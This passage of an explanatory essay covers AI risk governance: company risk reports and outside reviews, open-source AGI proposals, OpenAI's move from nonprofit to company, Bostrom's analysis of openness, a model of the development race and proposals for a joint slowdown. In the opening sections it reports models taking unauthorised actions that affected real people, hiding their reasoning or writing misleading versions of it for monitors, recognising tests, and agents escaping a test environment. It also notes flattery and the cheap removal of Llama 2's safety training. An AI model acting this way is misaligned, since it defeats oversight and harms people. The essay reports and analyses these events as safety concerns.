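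Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes an argument of this sort. It maintains that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the remaining faults from causing a catastrophe. It also admits that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less convincing.

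*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In one set of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

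METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or the safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their reason isn't very reassuring, because this protection disappears as models improve.

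Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, reached a similar view. According to Fortune, he said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

The most alarming evidence concerns models that outsiders can't examine. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people, who told her that these models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. If they are right, this weakens Google DeepMind's second line of defence as well as the first, because monitoring works much better when a model writes out its actual reasoning.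 The sources were anonymous and disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed, so the article is better evidence of how worried the staff are than of what the models can do.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it came from models OpenAI was still testing.

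## Openness, upbringing and the race between projects

Some people in the mid-2010s thought that who built the first AGI, how rushed they were, and what the machine experienced while it was learning would matter at least as much for a good outcome as design methods such as utility indifference and value learning.

### Raising an AGI in public

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought nobody could guarantee that a machine much cleverer than humans would treat humans well, so they looked for ways to improve the odds, using Goertzel's OpenCog as their example.

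Three of their nine proposals concern the machine's mind and education. It should be able to learn ethics in all the ways people do, such as remembering similar cases, sensing what others feel, reasoning from principles and forming habits. Its teachers should suit their lessons to its stage of development, so that it learns to share with its playmates before they teach it about justice. It should also have a few stable top-level goals and derive its other goals from them.

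Four more proposals concern the AGI's relations with people and other AGIs. People should be closely involved when it begins to improve itself, and the process should be slow. It should use the internet and learn from a wide range of people. People who disagree deeply should work out shared values for it, with the help of better online tools. It should also belong to a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which could correct any member that went wrong.

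The last two recommendations concern timing. Researchers should develop the ethics of AGI alongside the software, and they should start soon, while computers are slower, because the same ideas would then progress more slowly and ethics would have time to keep up. But starting early also brings the dangerous stage closer, so it helps only if people use the extra time well.

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development to a secret project, though they called this an intuition. Outsiders find mistakes in public code, and a secret group can be taken over or lose a member to a rival. They accepted that terrorists might copy an open AGI, but noted that terrorist groups make little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because their members rarely have the skills. This is less reassuring now that AI can supply some of those skills.

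The main objection to relying on upbringing is that a machine might not learn values as a child does. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that kind parents can raise kind children because evolution gave children brains that respond to kindness in particular ways. A lizard raised in the same family would not learn to be kind. A machine's design determines how it responds to its upbringing, so its designers still have to build the part that turns lessons into values.

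Goertzel and Pitt accepted some of this. They wrote that human empathy is rooted in the body, for example in an infant's physical contact with its parents, and that a robot or a chat program has no such history. This was one reason they wanted explicit goals instead of humanlike motives. But explicit goals bring back the problem of what the instructions leave out. They planned to start OpenCog's agents with a wish for their teacher's approval, which an agent can win without deserving it.

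Language models have since had something like this upbringing, learning from human writing and people's ratings. They have learned a lot about ethics, but their flattery and the attack on Hugging Face suggest that the objection is right, and that knowing people's values is different from adopting them. Even so, the material a model learns from clearly affects how it behaves.

### OpenAI and the argument over openness

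OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). It described itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk were the co-chairs. They and other backers, including the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

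Musk argued that if everyone had powerful AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. But the founders didn't intend to publish everything forever. In January 2016 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024.

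Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people who worried about AI safety feared letting a few people build AGI and choose its values. Others feared what would happen if everyone could build it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in its final form in 2017, gave the most thorough analysis. He thought openness was good in the short term because it spreads useful technology cheaply, but that its long-term effects were harder to judge.

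Openness would probably speed up AI progress a little. If superintelligence greatly extended people's lives, even a small speedup could matter a great deal to those alive now, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. Someone who cares equally about all future generations would put more weight on avoiding a catastrophe, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Safety research would gain little from greater openness, because most of it was likely to be open anyway.

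Bostrom's bigger worry was that openness would make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and several may be close to finishing at the same time. Suppose a system needs six months of safety work once it is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. A developer might also have to give up its lead if a safe version of the system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

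He agreed with Musk that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, partly because faults in shared code would affect every developer who used it. Someone would also be more likely to misuse powerful AI if more independent groups had it. That would be disastrous if, for example, an engineered microbe were much easier to release than to stop.

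Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and each project's goals. Outsiders are especially useful for checking safety, because developers have plenty of evidence of what their system can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. He also considered a policy of publishing code early and stopping later. This would avoid most of the danger, but a developer that can stop at any time hasn't committed itself to sharing the benefits of AGI, which was one of the main reasons for openness.

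### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already used a simple model to study the choice between speed and safety. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

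A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning at safety $s$ is worth $s$, while losing to a rival with the same safety is worth $s(1-e)$, so the difference is $se$ and the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team had a chance of $1/n$ of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added to the risk, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

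$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less chance of winning anyway, and so less to lose by cutting corners.

Now suppose every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.2. That gives the runner-up about a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing when $e$ is 1. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3. In general, a lead of $\Delta$ allows a safety of $\Delta/e$. Extra teams add to the danger here because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

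These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when $\mu$ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams that know where they stand in the race are more dangerous, because some of them learn that they have to take risks to win. In this example, two teams are completely careful when neither knows its position, but when they can see that they are nearly level, each tries to get ahead by taking fewer precautions than the other.

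However, if $\mu$ is 4, $e$ is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI determines everything that follows, so only the winner's precautions matter, and that the teams can't make binding agreements. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although training on human ratings made language models more useful as well as better behaved. Finally, it assumes that the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. The results are therefore no reason to hide evidence that AI is dangerous, since a team that had underestimated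 the risk might become more careful. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for estimating the chance of disaster.

Openness shortens the leading project's lead when it means sharing code, but it reduces enmity when it means credibly promising to share the benefits, because losing the race then matters less.

### Proposals for avoiding a race

Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed responses to AGI's risks in 2014. These ranged from doing nothing to giving up the technology altogether, and included regulating research, enhancing people's own abilities, confining the machines and giving them safe motives. One of the stranger ideas, which Goertzel and Pitt had also discussed, was an "AGI Nanny", a machine about as intelligent as a human that would police the world and stop anyone from building a more advanced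 one until people were ready. They saw no obvious way for it to come to power ethically.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments would ban AGI research. They argued that officials couldn't distinguish it from useful narrow AI before a dramatic breakthrough, and that afterward AGI would be too valuable to give up. They also thought a secret AI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. No major government has banned AGI research so far, though Goertzel and Pitt didn't foresee that the heads of the leading companies would ask for a slowdown.

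In January 2017, participants at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, drew up principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One was that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever were among the signatories. The principles had no means of enforcement, which is a serious weakness if the race model is roughly right, because a team can gain by breaking such a promise while its rivals keep it.

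### OpenAI becomes a company

OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project. The charter also said OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons.

Donors had given OpenAI only about $130 million of the planned $1 billion, and large models needed far more computing than that would buy. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

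In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft held roughly 27%. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this made the foundation one of the best-funded charities ever. However, all but one of the foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board, so the foundation is a weaker check on the company than an independent body would be.

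Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued over the change. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit. Its 2015 announcement contains no such promise, though it states an aim to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". By June, when OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, it was worth $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

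This history supports Bostrom's warning that openness is a poor commitment if a developer can reverse it. The founders may have been sincere, but nothing they announced in 2015 bound OpenAI to stay open once it needed investors.

### Models that anyone can download

The argument over openness is now mostly about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that anyone can run and retrain the model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest American models. Bostrom expected something close to this, with more groups near the front and computing power as a main difference between them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money.

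Open weights fit Goertzel and Pitt's hopes less well. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a bad motive by reading them the way programmers find mistakes in public code. Outsiders can still experiment on the models, and safety researchers often do. But outsiders can also undo the developers' safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.

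Supporters of openness think the benefits are worth the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun as saying that closed systems controlling what everyone reads are a greater danger than misuse of open ones. In July 2026 more than 50 organisations and individuals, including Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed a letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted a ban, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

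### Inspectors and a joint slowdown

Companies have also begun to let outsiders inspect models they haven't released. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

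This is the kind of openness Bostrom favoured, since it shows a company's precautions without giving its methods to rivals. It could also make agreements more practical, because a company has more reason to be careful if it can confirm that its competitors are too. But the inspectors still depend on the companies for access.

A company can also stop on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, Fortune reported. But stopping after an accident is easier than giving up a lead for six months when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In July, senior staff at several leading companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,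 had called in June for an international body that could slow AI development when necessary, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*.

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that American antitrust law might prevent it. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

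The subscribers have no objection to a company slowing down by itself. But a company in a close race has the most to lose by doing so, so their position would rule out the remedy that the race model suggests. They may still be right about the law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. It is less clear that the companies made an agreement, since four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything.

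Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to grant a narrow waiver permitting such talks. Altman said work on safety didn't need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share safety methods and warnings, but an agreement to delay products would be harder to defend without a change in the law or a government order.
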